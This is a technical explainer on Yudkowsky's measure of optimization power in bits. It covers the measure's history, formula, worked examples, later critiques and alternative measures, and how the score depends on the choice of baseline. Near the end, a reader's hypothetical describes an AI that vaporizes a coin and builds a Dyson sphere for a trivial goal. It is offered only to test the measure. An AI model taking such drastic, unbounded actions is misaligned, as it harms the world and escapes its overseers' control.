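# Measuring optimization in bits: Yudkowsky's 2008 definition and the claim that good outcomes are a small target

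## Why a measure of optimization was wanted in 2008

Optimization power measures how strongly a process pushes events toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering of preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, proposed it in a series of blog posts in 2008. He defined it as the improbability, in bits, of getting a result at least as good by random selection. The measure rests on the idea that good outcomes are a small target in a very large space of possibilities, which also shaped early arguments that advanced AI would miss what people value.

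In 2008 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote nearly every day on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson. His posts covered probability theory, evolution and ethics, but many supported the argument that a sufficiently capable AI could do great harm or great good to everyone alive, and that nobody yet knew how to ensure that it did good.

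Arguments about AI's impact tend to get stuck on the meaning of "intelligence". In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected readers to ask what he meant by the word, and he tried to make the question matter less. He argued that an AI that broke into computer networks, built molecular machinery and wiped out humanity would have killed everyone even if someone insisted that it was mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent". An AI with hardly any ability to steer the future could do little harm or good, whatever anyone decided about its mind. He concluded that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is both necessary and sufficient for discussing AI on a global scale.

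### The texts and their dates

Yudkowsky had the term years before he published the measure. In May 2004 Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a benevolent AI should aim at, warned readers that "Artificial Intelligence" was misleading terminology and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He later traced the general idea to a science-fiction story he had been trying to write. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, his post of 25 September 2008, describes the plot device: a physical effect, with no mind and no evolution in it, that narrowed the range of possible outcomes. Until then he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as a pair of opposites. A third case made him look for what all three had in common, and he found it in the squeezing of the future into a narrow region of what is possible. (He gave no year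 for this, and admitted that he was unsure in what order the events of that period had happened.)

The first full treatment is a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which defines an optimization process but does not quantify one. Yudkowsky (2006) dated his draft 31 August 2006. Later writers usually cite the chapter as Yudkowsky (2008) because Oxford University Press published the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2008.

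Yudkowsky introduced the measure in his blog post *Optimization*, on 13 September 2008, in two short paragraphs followed by a long list of remarks. Six weeks later he returned to the subject in more detail, publishing a post a day. *Belief in Intelligence* (25 October) discusses what it means to credit someone with skill when you can't foresee their moves. *Aiming at the Target* (26 October) covers the ranking of outcomes, and *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October) explains the measure at greater length. He used the measure to define intelligence in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October) and defended that definition in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (29 October).

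### One term for natural selection, engineers and machines

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted a new term. He argued that people understand other minds by imagining themselves in their place, and that this fails badly for anything that is not human. As an example, he cited the many biologists before the 1960s who expected natural selection to produce results humans would find pleasant. They found elaborate reasons why it would, because they were in effect asking what they would have done in its place.

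Yudkowsky worried that even distinguishing a machine's capabilities from its motives still meant describing it the way we describe a person. He used the distinction himself to expose what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is to argue that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument ignores whether the superintelligence would have a motive to bake them. For a more general view, he introduced the optimization process, a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces to produce coherent real-world effects". By the target he meant the region of possible futures into which the process steers. For example, of all the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms, only an infinitesimal fraction would make a working vehicle, and the designer hit that fraction.

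This definition only sorts futures into those inside the target and those outside it, so it cannot rank one hit above another. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts added a ranking, which made it possible to measure optimization.

Yudkowsky deliberately used the term "optimization" for very different processes. In an earlier post, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he treated natural selection and human intelligence as two special cases. Selection favours genes that replicate efficiently, and human preferences are much more complicated, but both produce designs that randomly shuffling parts would almost never yield. He granted that neither has a strictly consistent set of preferences, so the description is approximate. Using one term for both let him compare them. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything, he wrote, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred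 interdependent parts in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky also chose the word "process" rather than "optimizer" to leave room for more than the people doing the designing. A reader of *Optimization* had pointed out that a gifted car designer in the early 1900s could not have built what the same person could build today, since so much depends on the surrounding economy and on earlier discoveries. Yudkowsky agreed, answering that a nuclear power plant takes more than one crew of engineers, including an economy and a history of science.

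"Friendly AI", a term from the same vocabulary, is primarily the chapter's name for a field, the knowledge needed to create a powerful optimization process with a particular, beneficial target. It could also mean the product, an AI with motivations that its makers had specified. Yudkowsky capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish it from ordinary friendliness, though not everyone followed him. In November 2008 Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky corrected him in a reply reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), saying that he applied the word to final behaviour and to terminal values, the things a system pursues for their own sake. Under this usage, a mind more powerful than every rival could be quite Friendly if it did not go around killing people or ordering them about.

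### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to show what one knows when one knows that something is optimizing. A person playing Deep Blue has little idea what move it will make next, and even less idea what the final position will be, but can be confident that the position will be a win for Deep Blue. By contrast, predicting where billiard balls will stop after a shot normally requires following every collision. In *Optimization*, he drew from these examples the rule of thumb that it is useful to regard a process as optimizing when knowing its goals helps more in predicting the outcome than knowing its exact internal state and actions.

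In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky replaced the machine with Kasparov and compared him with a generator of random moves. The generator chooses each move with the probability that an ordinary player would assign to Kasparov making it. That player finds the two opponents equally hard to predict at every turn but expects to lose only to Kasparov, because of what the player believes about where Kasparov is steering the game and how good he is at it.

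The chapter also gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a different route. To make this prediction, he has to know that the friend wants to get him to the airport and drives well enough to do it.

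Yudkowsky had judged Deep Blue differently in a September 1999 email with the subject line *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*. He wrote that brute force had crushed Kasparov and that the machine's feat "cannot be compared to cognition". That claim is still consistent with his later posts, because the prediction that the machine will win is equally good whether or not its search resembles thought.

Readers immediately disagreed about what counts as an optimization process. Yudkowsky had ended *Aiming at the Target* by denying that stars are optimization processes. Tim Tyler replied that they are, because they maximise the production of entropy. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that a thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature without planning anything. He was objecting to Yudkowsky's talk of planning, but his example also raises a problem for the rule of thumb, since one can predict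 the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on. If a thermostat is an optimization process, it is presumably a weak one, and a measure of optimization is needed to say how weak.

### Earlier definitions of intelligence

By 2008, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had already collected 71 definitions of intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts inside. He singled out three of the 18 from AI researchers. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two pioneers of AI systems built on stored knowledge,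 called it the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks beforehand like an immense search space.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and the three earlier definitions already contain most of that idea. Legg and Hutter's includes a wide range of environments, Kurzweil's includes efficient use of resources, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's includes the search for something rare in a huge space. Yudkowsky thought Lenat and Feigenbaum's version was about as close as one could come to his "without actually measuring optimization power in bits". He was also uneasy about the word "goal". He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that electrons have no goals, and that people who hear the word imagine an agent with desires. They then wonder whether an AI might realise that its goals were not what the programmers meant. That thought comes less easily when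 the AI is described only as something that narrows the future.

Yudkowsky thought the obvious measures of optimization were each flawed. An IQ test compares humans with humans, and he likened relying on one to the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" score standardised on the average pigeon. Average utility is a numerical score for how much an agent values what it gets. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so the scores of two agents with different preferences cannot be compared. A senior AI researcher had once suggested adding up a system's memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but Yudkowsky thought these should count as resources the system uses rather than as a measure of what it achieves. The improbability of the result avoids these problems because it has no built-in comparison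 with humans, needs no utility scale, and measures what the process achieved.

The measure of optimization power ignores the resources used. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimization power by those resources to measure intelligence. Hanson replied that this division made little sense, and that an economist would instead describe how output on a given task varies with each of several inputs. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He conceded that a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and a mind that achieves 80 bits with two trillion need not be equally well designed, and that he might have to settle for ranking intelligences without measuring them. He still measured optimization power itself in bits, but accepted that nobody could compute them exactly for most real problems.

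### Four terms

The measure rests on four ideas, all of them simple when the example is small.

An outcome space is the set of results under consideration. For a bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits each, it is the 1,000 possible settings.

A preference ordering ranks those results from worse to better. Yudkowsky's example in *Aiming at the Target* has five outcomes, written A < B ~ C < D ~ E. A is the worst, B and C are equally good, and D and E are tied for best. The ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so D may be slightly or enormously better than C. He pictured the ordering as an archery target in which each ring holds outcomes of equal rank and the best are at the centre.

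The baseline represents what would happen without optimization. It assigns each outcome, or group of outcomes, a probability or a share of the space of possible outcomes. For a drive to the supermarket, one possible baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction and so has a small chance of arriving within the hour.

A bit is one halving of probability. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the right one counts as one bit of optimization. The 2006 chapter's discussion of evolution includes a hypothetical adaptation that needs ten genes, each present independently in half the population. Only one organism in 1,024 has all ten, which corresponds to ten bits. Optimization power is likewise the number of halvings needed to get from the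 whole outcome space, weighted by the baseline, to the outcomes at least as good as the one the process reached.

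## How the number of bits is calculated

Let y be an outcome drawn at random from the baseline. The optimization power of reaching outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ⪰ x)

where y ⪰ x means that y ranks at least as high as x. The probability therefore covers x itself, everything tied with x and everything better. Yudkowsky gave the recipe in words in *Optimization*, where he counted states and divided by the size of the whole space. An infinite space rules out counting, so there he integrated over a measure instead. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, use a probability distribution as the measure, which makes the number easy to read: it is the default chance of doing at least this well, expressed in bits.

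### Eight outcomes, one in a million and a Toyota

If eight outcomes are equally likely and there are no ties, two of them are at least as good as the second best, so reaching the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

| Outcome reached | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 |
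| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

Each move up the ranking adds more bits than the one before. Moving from the worst outcome to the second worst adds 0.19 bits, and moving from the second best to the best adds 1 bit.

Ties lower the score, because everything tied with the outcome counts as at least as good. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), which attempts to build a formal theory on Yudkowsky's measure, ranks the eight possible sequences of three coin tosses by their number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have two heads or more.

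A one-in-a-million result scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounded to 20 in 2008. The 19.9 figure comes from the entry *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts his old posts. The entry first defines the score as the logarithm of the reciprocal of "the probability of the result", and adds "that good or better" only in the example that follows. Without that qualification, a losing ticket in a million-ticket lottery would score the same as the winning one, because each ticket is equally improbable.

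Nobody can calculate the fraction for the Toyota Corolla. Yudkowsky put the car at roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and no one can list the arrangements of that many atoms, let alone rank them. He did offer a kind of lower bound: someone who tried one random arrangement per Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) would wait many ages of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. The universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck intervals old, which is close to 2²⁰², so his claim puts the wagon above 202 bits. The Corolla must score higher, since most running vehicles that one could build from the same atoms would suit a driver less well. Both estimates rest on intuition about car parts rather than measurement.

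Biologists use almost the same calculation. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) describes "functional information", which Jack Szostak and his co-workers introduced. The number of bits depends on the fraction of a system's configurations that perform some function to at least a given degree. The degree of function might be how much an enzyme speeds up a reaction, or the smallest disturbance that would break up a sand dune.

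### What follows from the formula

The formula uses utilities only to compare outcomes, so changing the utilities without changing their order doesn't change the number of bits. Three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 get the same scores as they would with utilities of 1 million, 2 million and 3 million.

No process can score higher than the best outcome, which scores 3 bits in the table above. A brilliant chooser and a merely competent one therefore get the same score if both always pick the best of eight options.

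The outcomes worth k bits or more are all those at or above a certain rank, and by the formula the baseline chance of reaching that rank is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A random draw from the baseline therefore scores 10 bits or more at most once in 1,024 draws, on average. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky concluded from this that a highly optimized event is strong evidence that an optimization process produced it.

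A reader of the post objected that this looked like the fallacy behind p-values, which measure how often chance would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Weighing the evidence requires comparing how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and without one. If any optimizer worth considering would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 draws. The reader was right, because the number of bits measures how badly chance explains a result but not how well an optimizer would explain it.

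Outcomes picked at random also score above zero on average. The last column of the table averages 1.09 bits. For n equally likely, strictly ranked outcomes, the average is log₂ n − (log₂ n!)/n, which rises toward 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, as n grows. With a continuous baseline and no ties, the average is exactly 1/ln 2, because the share of outcomes at least as good as a random draw is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and −log₂ averages 1/ln 2 over that range. Ties lower the average, to 0.82 bits for Altair's coin tosses. A single result worth one bit is therefore no sign of optimization.

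Altair noted that a random state has an even chance of beating the median state, which has one bit, so he called one bit the "default" amount, in some sense. This bothered him slightly because he would have expected an average state to score zero and the worst state to score below zero. He therefore worked with differences between scores. Going from the fifth best to the second best of eight states gains 2 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits, regardless of which state scores zero.

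Some systems move to higher-ranked states without help. For these, Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, also subtracts the average gain over a range of starting states and calls the result counterfactual optimization. This gives the measure a more sensible zero. But Mateusz Bagiński (2024) points out in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* that the subtracted term is the same whichever agent is acting, so it cannot change which agent scores highest.

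### Entropy relative to a preference ordering

Yudkowsky thought his formula amounted to calculating the entropy of something. Entropy is, loosely, disorder, and negentropy is its opposite. He suggested calling the quantity the negentropy of a system relative to a preference ordering. He used the example of a switch that saves or destroys the world to explain how this negentropy could rise while physical entropy never falls.

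Once someone forces the switch to the good setting, two possible starting positions lead to one final position. The second law of thermodynamics requires the lost bit of entropy to go somewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat radiated into space. Because people care about the switch and not the photon, the universe has become more orderly relative to what they want, though its total entropy has not gone down. Yudkowsky added that this works only because preferences depend on just a few variables. A mind that cared equally about every photon could never make the universe more orderly by its own standards.

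The physics is correct, but releasing waste heat is only one of the options. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), which draws on work with Aram Ebtekar, Daniel C describes three ways to reduce the entropy of one part of the world without reducing the total. An agent can release heat. It can measure what it wants to change and keep the record, in which case its memory gains the entropy. Or it can use information it already has. If its memory already holds the switch's position, it can set the switch correctly without adding entropy anywhere, because its memory still records the original position. Yudkowsky excluded this last case when he said that nobody knew the setting.

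The term "negentropy" is harder to defend, because entropy in information theory describes a whole probability distribution. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability over all outcomes. Yudkowsky's formula takes −log₂ of the probability of a single event, "something at least this good". Altair calls this quantity surprisal, its standard name, and says in a footnote that one could also call it the negentropy of that event.

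When all outcomes are equally likely, the optimization power of an outcome equals the drop in uncertainty from learning only that the result was at least that good. Eight such outcomes have 3 bits of entropy, and someone who learns only that the result was one of the top two has 1 bit of uncertainty left. The drop is 2 bits, which is also the optimization power of the second-best outcome.

Optimization power doesn't match the reduction in entropy when the baseline is uneven. Suppose a neglected garden bed stays bare with probability 3/4 and otherwise grows one of four crops, all equally likely and equally good. A gardener who makes sure that something grows, but leaves the choice of crop to chance, exerts 2 bits of optimization power, because the baseline chance of a crop is 1/4. But the entropy of the outcome rises from 1.31 bits to 2.

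KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the baseline is restricted to outcomes at least as good as x, the KL divergence of the restricted distribution from the original is exactly OP(x), for any baseline. In the garden example, it is 2 bits. The term "negentropy" is accurate only when the baseline is uniform.

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to build the rest of information theory on the same basis, starting with an "entropy" equal to the average optimization power of a random draw from a distribution. Without ties, this entropy is 1.44 bits for every continuous distribution, however spread out or concentrated, so it doesn't measure uncertainty as an entropy should.

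Some recent work uses "bits of optimization" to mean a reduction in ordinary entropy, which is measured without reference to preferences. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. An agent that uses information about its surroundings may reduce their entropy by more than any agent could without that information. The theorem limits the extra reduction to the number of bits of information the agent's actions carry about the starting state.

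In the example, a guessing game, a computer picks a random string of five binary digits, which has 5 bits of entropy. If the player enters the same string, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees none of the digits can reduce the output's entropy to 4.94 bits, a player who sees one can reduce it to 4.85, and a player who sees all five can reduce it to zero by forcing 00000 every time. If 00000 is the worst string in somebody's ranking, the player who sees all five digits has removed all 5 bits of entropy but exerted no optimization power. Entropy reduction measures how predictable a process makes the result, regardless of how good the result is.

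Daniel C prefers another kind of entropy, the length of the shortest program that describes a state. It is defined for a single state and barely depends on anyone's beliefs, which is an advantage when measuring how much work a physical system can do. Like ordinary entropy, it is unrelated to preferences.

### Scoring a plan instead of an outcome

Because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed, Yudkowsky extended the measure from outcomes to plans. This also requires a utility function, which records how much better one outcome is than another, and the probabilities of each plan's possible outcomes. These determine each plan's expected utility. One then calculates the share of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as that of the plan being measured.

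Suppose a hiker can choose among 64 routes to a mountain hut and cares only about arriving before dark. If only four routes, including the one she takes, give her at least a 90% chance of doing so, her plan scores log₂(64/4) = 4 bits, even if a storm forces her to turn back.

The probabilities come from whoever is doing the scoring, which Yudkowsky recognized as a difficulty. If the hiker knows the mountain better than her judge does, she may choose an excellent plan that looks mediocre to the judge, who will then underrate her. The main sign of this would be that she keeps doing better than the judge expects. Yudkowsky used the same approach to explain how a Corolla can count as optimized when hardly anyone values one for its own sake. A judge ranks devices by how well they serve the things that people do value.

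MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score an action more simply, by averaging the bits of the outcomes it might produce. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst of eight outcomes scores 1.5 bits. This method doesn't require a separate utility function, but it uses the bits as one. In a comment on their post, Altair gave an example with five states, ranked A < B < C < D < E. One gamble offers a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If all five states are equally likely under the baseline, however, the first gamble averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second scores higher even if A is the end of the world. Bagiński makes the general point that adding or averaging bits treats them as a value function. He doubts that a ranking alone is much use for comparing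 agents when outcomes are uncertain, as they almost always are in practice.

### What a ranking leaves out

Reaching the second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up post by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, gives the three outcomes utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the worst and the best scores 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

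Ties also cause sudden jumps. The best of eight outcomes is worth 3 bits if it is even slightly better than the second best. If the two are tied, each is worth 2 bits.

Altair doesn't regard any of this as a defect. He sees optimization as movement up an ordering, whatever causes it, and utilities as belonging to agents, a narrower class of things that have to choose between gambles. Natural selection makes no such choices; it produces mutations, and some of the mutants die. His answer is reasonable if the question is how surprising a result would be without optimization, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much better off the result leaves them.

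### Attempts to bring utilities in

The obvious fix is to weight outcomes by their utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured every utility from the worst outcome, calculated the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x, and took −log₂ of that fraction. Adding a constant to all the utilities or multiplying them by a positive number should not change the result, and measuring from the worst outcome ensures that it doesn't.

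The repair does not fix the case that prompted it. The worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the outcomes from the second worst upward make up all of it, and the second worst always scores zero bits. With three outcomes, the middle one scores zero whether it is nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

Its dependence on the worst outcome causes another problem, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel did notice. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding a disaster with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits by their formula, although they wrote that such an addition could make it arbitrarily low. The new score is almost exactly what Yudkowsky's original measure gives. Measured from −1,000, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, so the differences between them hardly affect the score, and the information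 that the repair was supposed to add is lost.

Altair tried a simpler measure in 2012. In the setting of *Optimisation Measures*, it amounts to dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the initial expected utility. Adding a constant to every utility undesirably changes the result. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%, but if 9 is added to every utility, the same rise becomes 10 to 11 and counts as 10%.

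John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility to bits through a code that describes every possible state of the world, with shorter descriptions for the states that someone prefers. Piles of lumber get a long description and a finished house a short one, so building the house shortens the description of the world. Wentworth constructed such a code from a utility function by giving each state a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. The ideal length for a state's description is −log₂ of that probability, which equals a constant minus the utility. Raising expected utility by one unit therefore shortens the expected description by one bit.

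For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the code lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits, so going from the worst outcome to the best saves 4 bits. Doubling the utilities leaves everyone's preferences unchanged but raises the saving to 8 bits. Wentworth knew that any positive rescaling would work, and said that each utility function has a whole family of codes. He wanted to show that maximizing utility is the same as making the world resemble a particular model, and that result still holds, but he wasn't proposing a measure of optimization power. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped to get such a measure from it as well, and concluded that its bits were just relabeled units of utility.

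They then asked whether any measure could do everything they wanted. *Optimisation Measures* sets six formal conditions for a score that depends on the baseline, on the probabilities an action gives to each outcome, and on the utilities:

- Small changes in any of these make only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.
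- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- Tossing a coin to choose between two actions scores the average of the two.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's outcomes, meets only the two conditions on rescaling and the one about the coin. The average is zero only if the action is certain to produce the worst outcome, which is why a random draw scored 1.09 bits earlier.

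Some measures satisfy all six conditions, but they are all rescaled versions of expected utility. The coin condition requires the score to be an average, over outcomes, of some number assigned to each outcome. Since higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, those numbers must rank every gamble as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the utilities, apart from a choice of zero and unit. For example, one can divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. This is a sound measure, but it no longer measures improbability.

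The theorem shows impossibility only with a seventh condition, that the measure be interesting and not weird, which nobody has defined. People call it an impossibility result, but that is slightly too strong. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called it moderately strong evidence, because the unit could still depend on the baseline and the utilities in some subtle, useful way.

One can also drop the condition that higher expected utility always means more optimization. A commenter doubted this condition, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should count as less optimization than working a dull job that pays better. The reply was that one might want to give credit only for *useful* optimization. These are two different ideas of what to measure, how hard a result is to bring about and how much good it does, and no formula will reconcile them.

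Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the coin condition instead. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action did. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have produced that gain. He measured disturbance by KL divergence, which generally changes when the two distributions are swapped. In the direction that *Optimisation Measures* uses, making a fair switch come out right 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits, and making it come out right every time scores infinity. In the opposite direction, the scores are 0.53 bits and 1 bit, and the 1 bit matches Yudkowsky's measure.

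Measured in the opposite direction, the distribution that disturbs the baseline least for a given expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by an exponential of its utility. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses such a distribution, which it calls a "Boltzmann optimizer", with a parameter for "optimizing power". At zero, the baseline is unchanged. Higher values move probability toward the more valuable states, and very high values put nearly all of it on the best. The parameter is not measured in bits. For a fair switch with utilities of 0 and 1, a value of 1 moves the distribution 0.16 bits from the baseline, and a value of 10 moves it 0.999 bits. The parameter also has Wentworth's problem with units, since doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling the parameter.

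*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also counts outcomes, but uses the count to measure how many bits of information about the true reward function, the one that captures what people actually want, are needed to pick out a safe outcome. An outcome is safe if that function gives it at least a certain score. In a simplified case, the number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the typical share of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in 1,024 is safe, about 10 bits are needed. Yudkowsky's formula also gives 10 bits for an outcome that only just reaches the threshold, but his bits measure how unlikely it is to reach the threshold by chance when the ranking of outcomes is already settled, while the paper's bits measure how much someone has to find out about the ranking.

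## What the choice of outcome space and baseline does to the number

To calculate optimization power, someone has to supply a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. The LessWrong wiki describes a one-in-a-million result as one that would take a million random tries to match. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks what those tries are. Different answers can give vastly different numbers of bits for the same process and result.

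Suppose someone sets ten switches to "up", which is the best arrangement. The score depends on how the switches would have behaved otherwise.

| Behaviour of the switches without intervention | Chance that all ten are up | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each is up half the time, independently | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Each is up 90% of the time, independently | 35% | 1.5 |
| Each is up 10% of the time, independently | 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 |
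| One lever moves all ten together and is up half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 |

In both the first and last rows, each switch is up half the time. The score therefore depends on whether the switches move together as well as on how often each one is up.

### More or less detailed lists

The score also depends on how finely outcomes are divided. With one good outcome and one bad one, counted equally, success scores 1 bit. If failure is split into 1,023 outcomes and every outcome still counts equally, the same success scores 10 bits. If success is instead split into 1,023 equally good outcomes and failure is left as one, success scores 0.0014 bits.

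A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an absurd example of how the choice of outcome space affects the number. In this example, one outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and a "zillion" others are different ways of breaking them. Anything that ranks the first outcome highest then looks like an extremely strong optimizer as long as the laws hold.

Scores based on a list of actions have the same problem. *A universal score for optimizers* (levin, 2018) proposes a similar score that depends on the share of available actions that would have served the agent at least as well as the one it took. Alex Mennen pointed out that merging several very similar actions into one changes this score. If two of a robot's eight actions are equally good and better than the rest, choosing either scores 2 bits. If the two differ only in which hand presses a button, and someone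 counts them as one action, the score becomes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

Splitting an outcome into several doesn't change the score if their probabilities add up to the original and the ranking treats them as equally good. When the 1,023 failures have a combined probability of one half, success scores 1 bit however many failures are listed. This is a good reason to start from probabilities instead of counting outcomes. But splitting can change the score if the ranking distinguishes between the new outcomes. Suppose the good outcome is split into 512 equally likely versions, each better than the last by an amount hardly anyone would notice. The best version now scores 10 bits, while the worst still scores 1.

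When outcomes vary continuously, counting them equally can mean different things, depending on the scale used. Suppose a gardener wants the largest possible square lawn, up to 10 metres a side, and manages 9 metres. The lawn scores 3.3 bits if all side lengths are equally likely, but 2.4 bits if all areas are. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair notes that stretching or shrinking the scale makes no difference as long as the order of the states is preserved. That is true once the probabilities are fixed, but here they depend on which scale is chosen.

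The score also depends on how many results are counted. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely positions scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, the two results together score 6 bits, because there were 64 possible pairs. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* found it odd that running a machine again should make it more powerful, and proposed using the average score per run. Yudkowsky had similarly noticed that Deep Blue's programmers did the work of optimization once, while the machine had to do it again in every game.

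### The coin, the password and the endless search

Another reader of the same post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power a search of the universe for any sign that the coin still exists. The AI scores slightly less than 1 bit for all of this.

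The score is so low because the AI regards everything except heads as equally good, and the coin already had about an even chance of not landing heads. The sphere only makes success more certain, and raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9999% adds about 0.01 bits when averaged over the possible outcomes. If an opponent had rigged the coin to land heads 1,023 times in 1,024, preventing heads would score 10 bits, although the AI would be no more capable.

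*How to measure optimisation power* suggests instead measuring how far the world has moved from the status quo. That would give a high score to the Dyson sphere, but also to an asteroid strike.

The same reader raised the case of a dim person who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then bring about far more than Einstein could, by thinking of an action that would never occur to Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Hanson had already asked what distinguished the measure from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. The password case is therefore no objection to using bits to measure power.

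To score a process, someone has to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin. If the password is ten random lower-case letters, logging in scores 47 bits against a baseline of random typing. It scores almost nothing against a baseline of what people usually do when they know the password to an account holding a fortune, because they usually log in. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant attached the score to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm. On that view, the password is also part of the system, and 47 bits is the right score.

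Tim Tyler raised the problem of search spaces with no upper limit on size. Someone looking for the shortest program that does a certain job could in principle try programs of any length. Tyler also observed that enlarging a space often makes no difference to the problem. In compressing the human genome, it hardly matters whether the limit on program size is 1 gigabyte or 10. But if every program is counted equally, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

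Counting all outcomes equally doesn't work when the number of possible outcomes has no limit. For example, if a machine prints a whole number and smaller numbers rank higher, always printing 0 scores 33 bits when there is room for ten digits and 66 when there is room for twenty. The score grows without bound as more digits are allowed. If larger numbers rank higher instead, almost every possible number ranks above whatever the machine prints, so its score shrinks towards zero.

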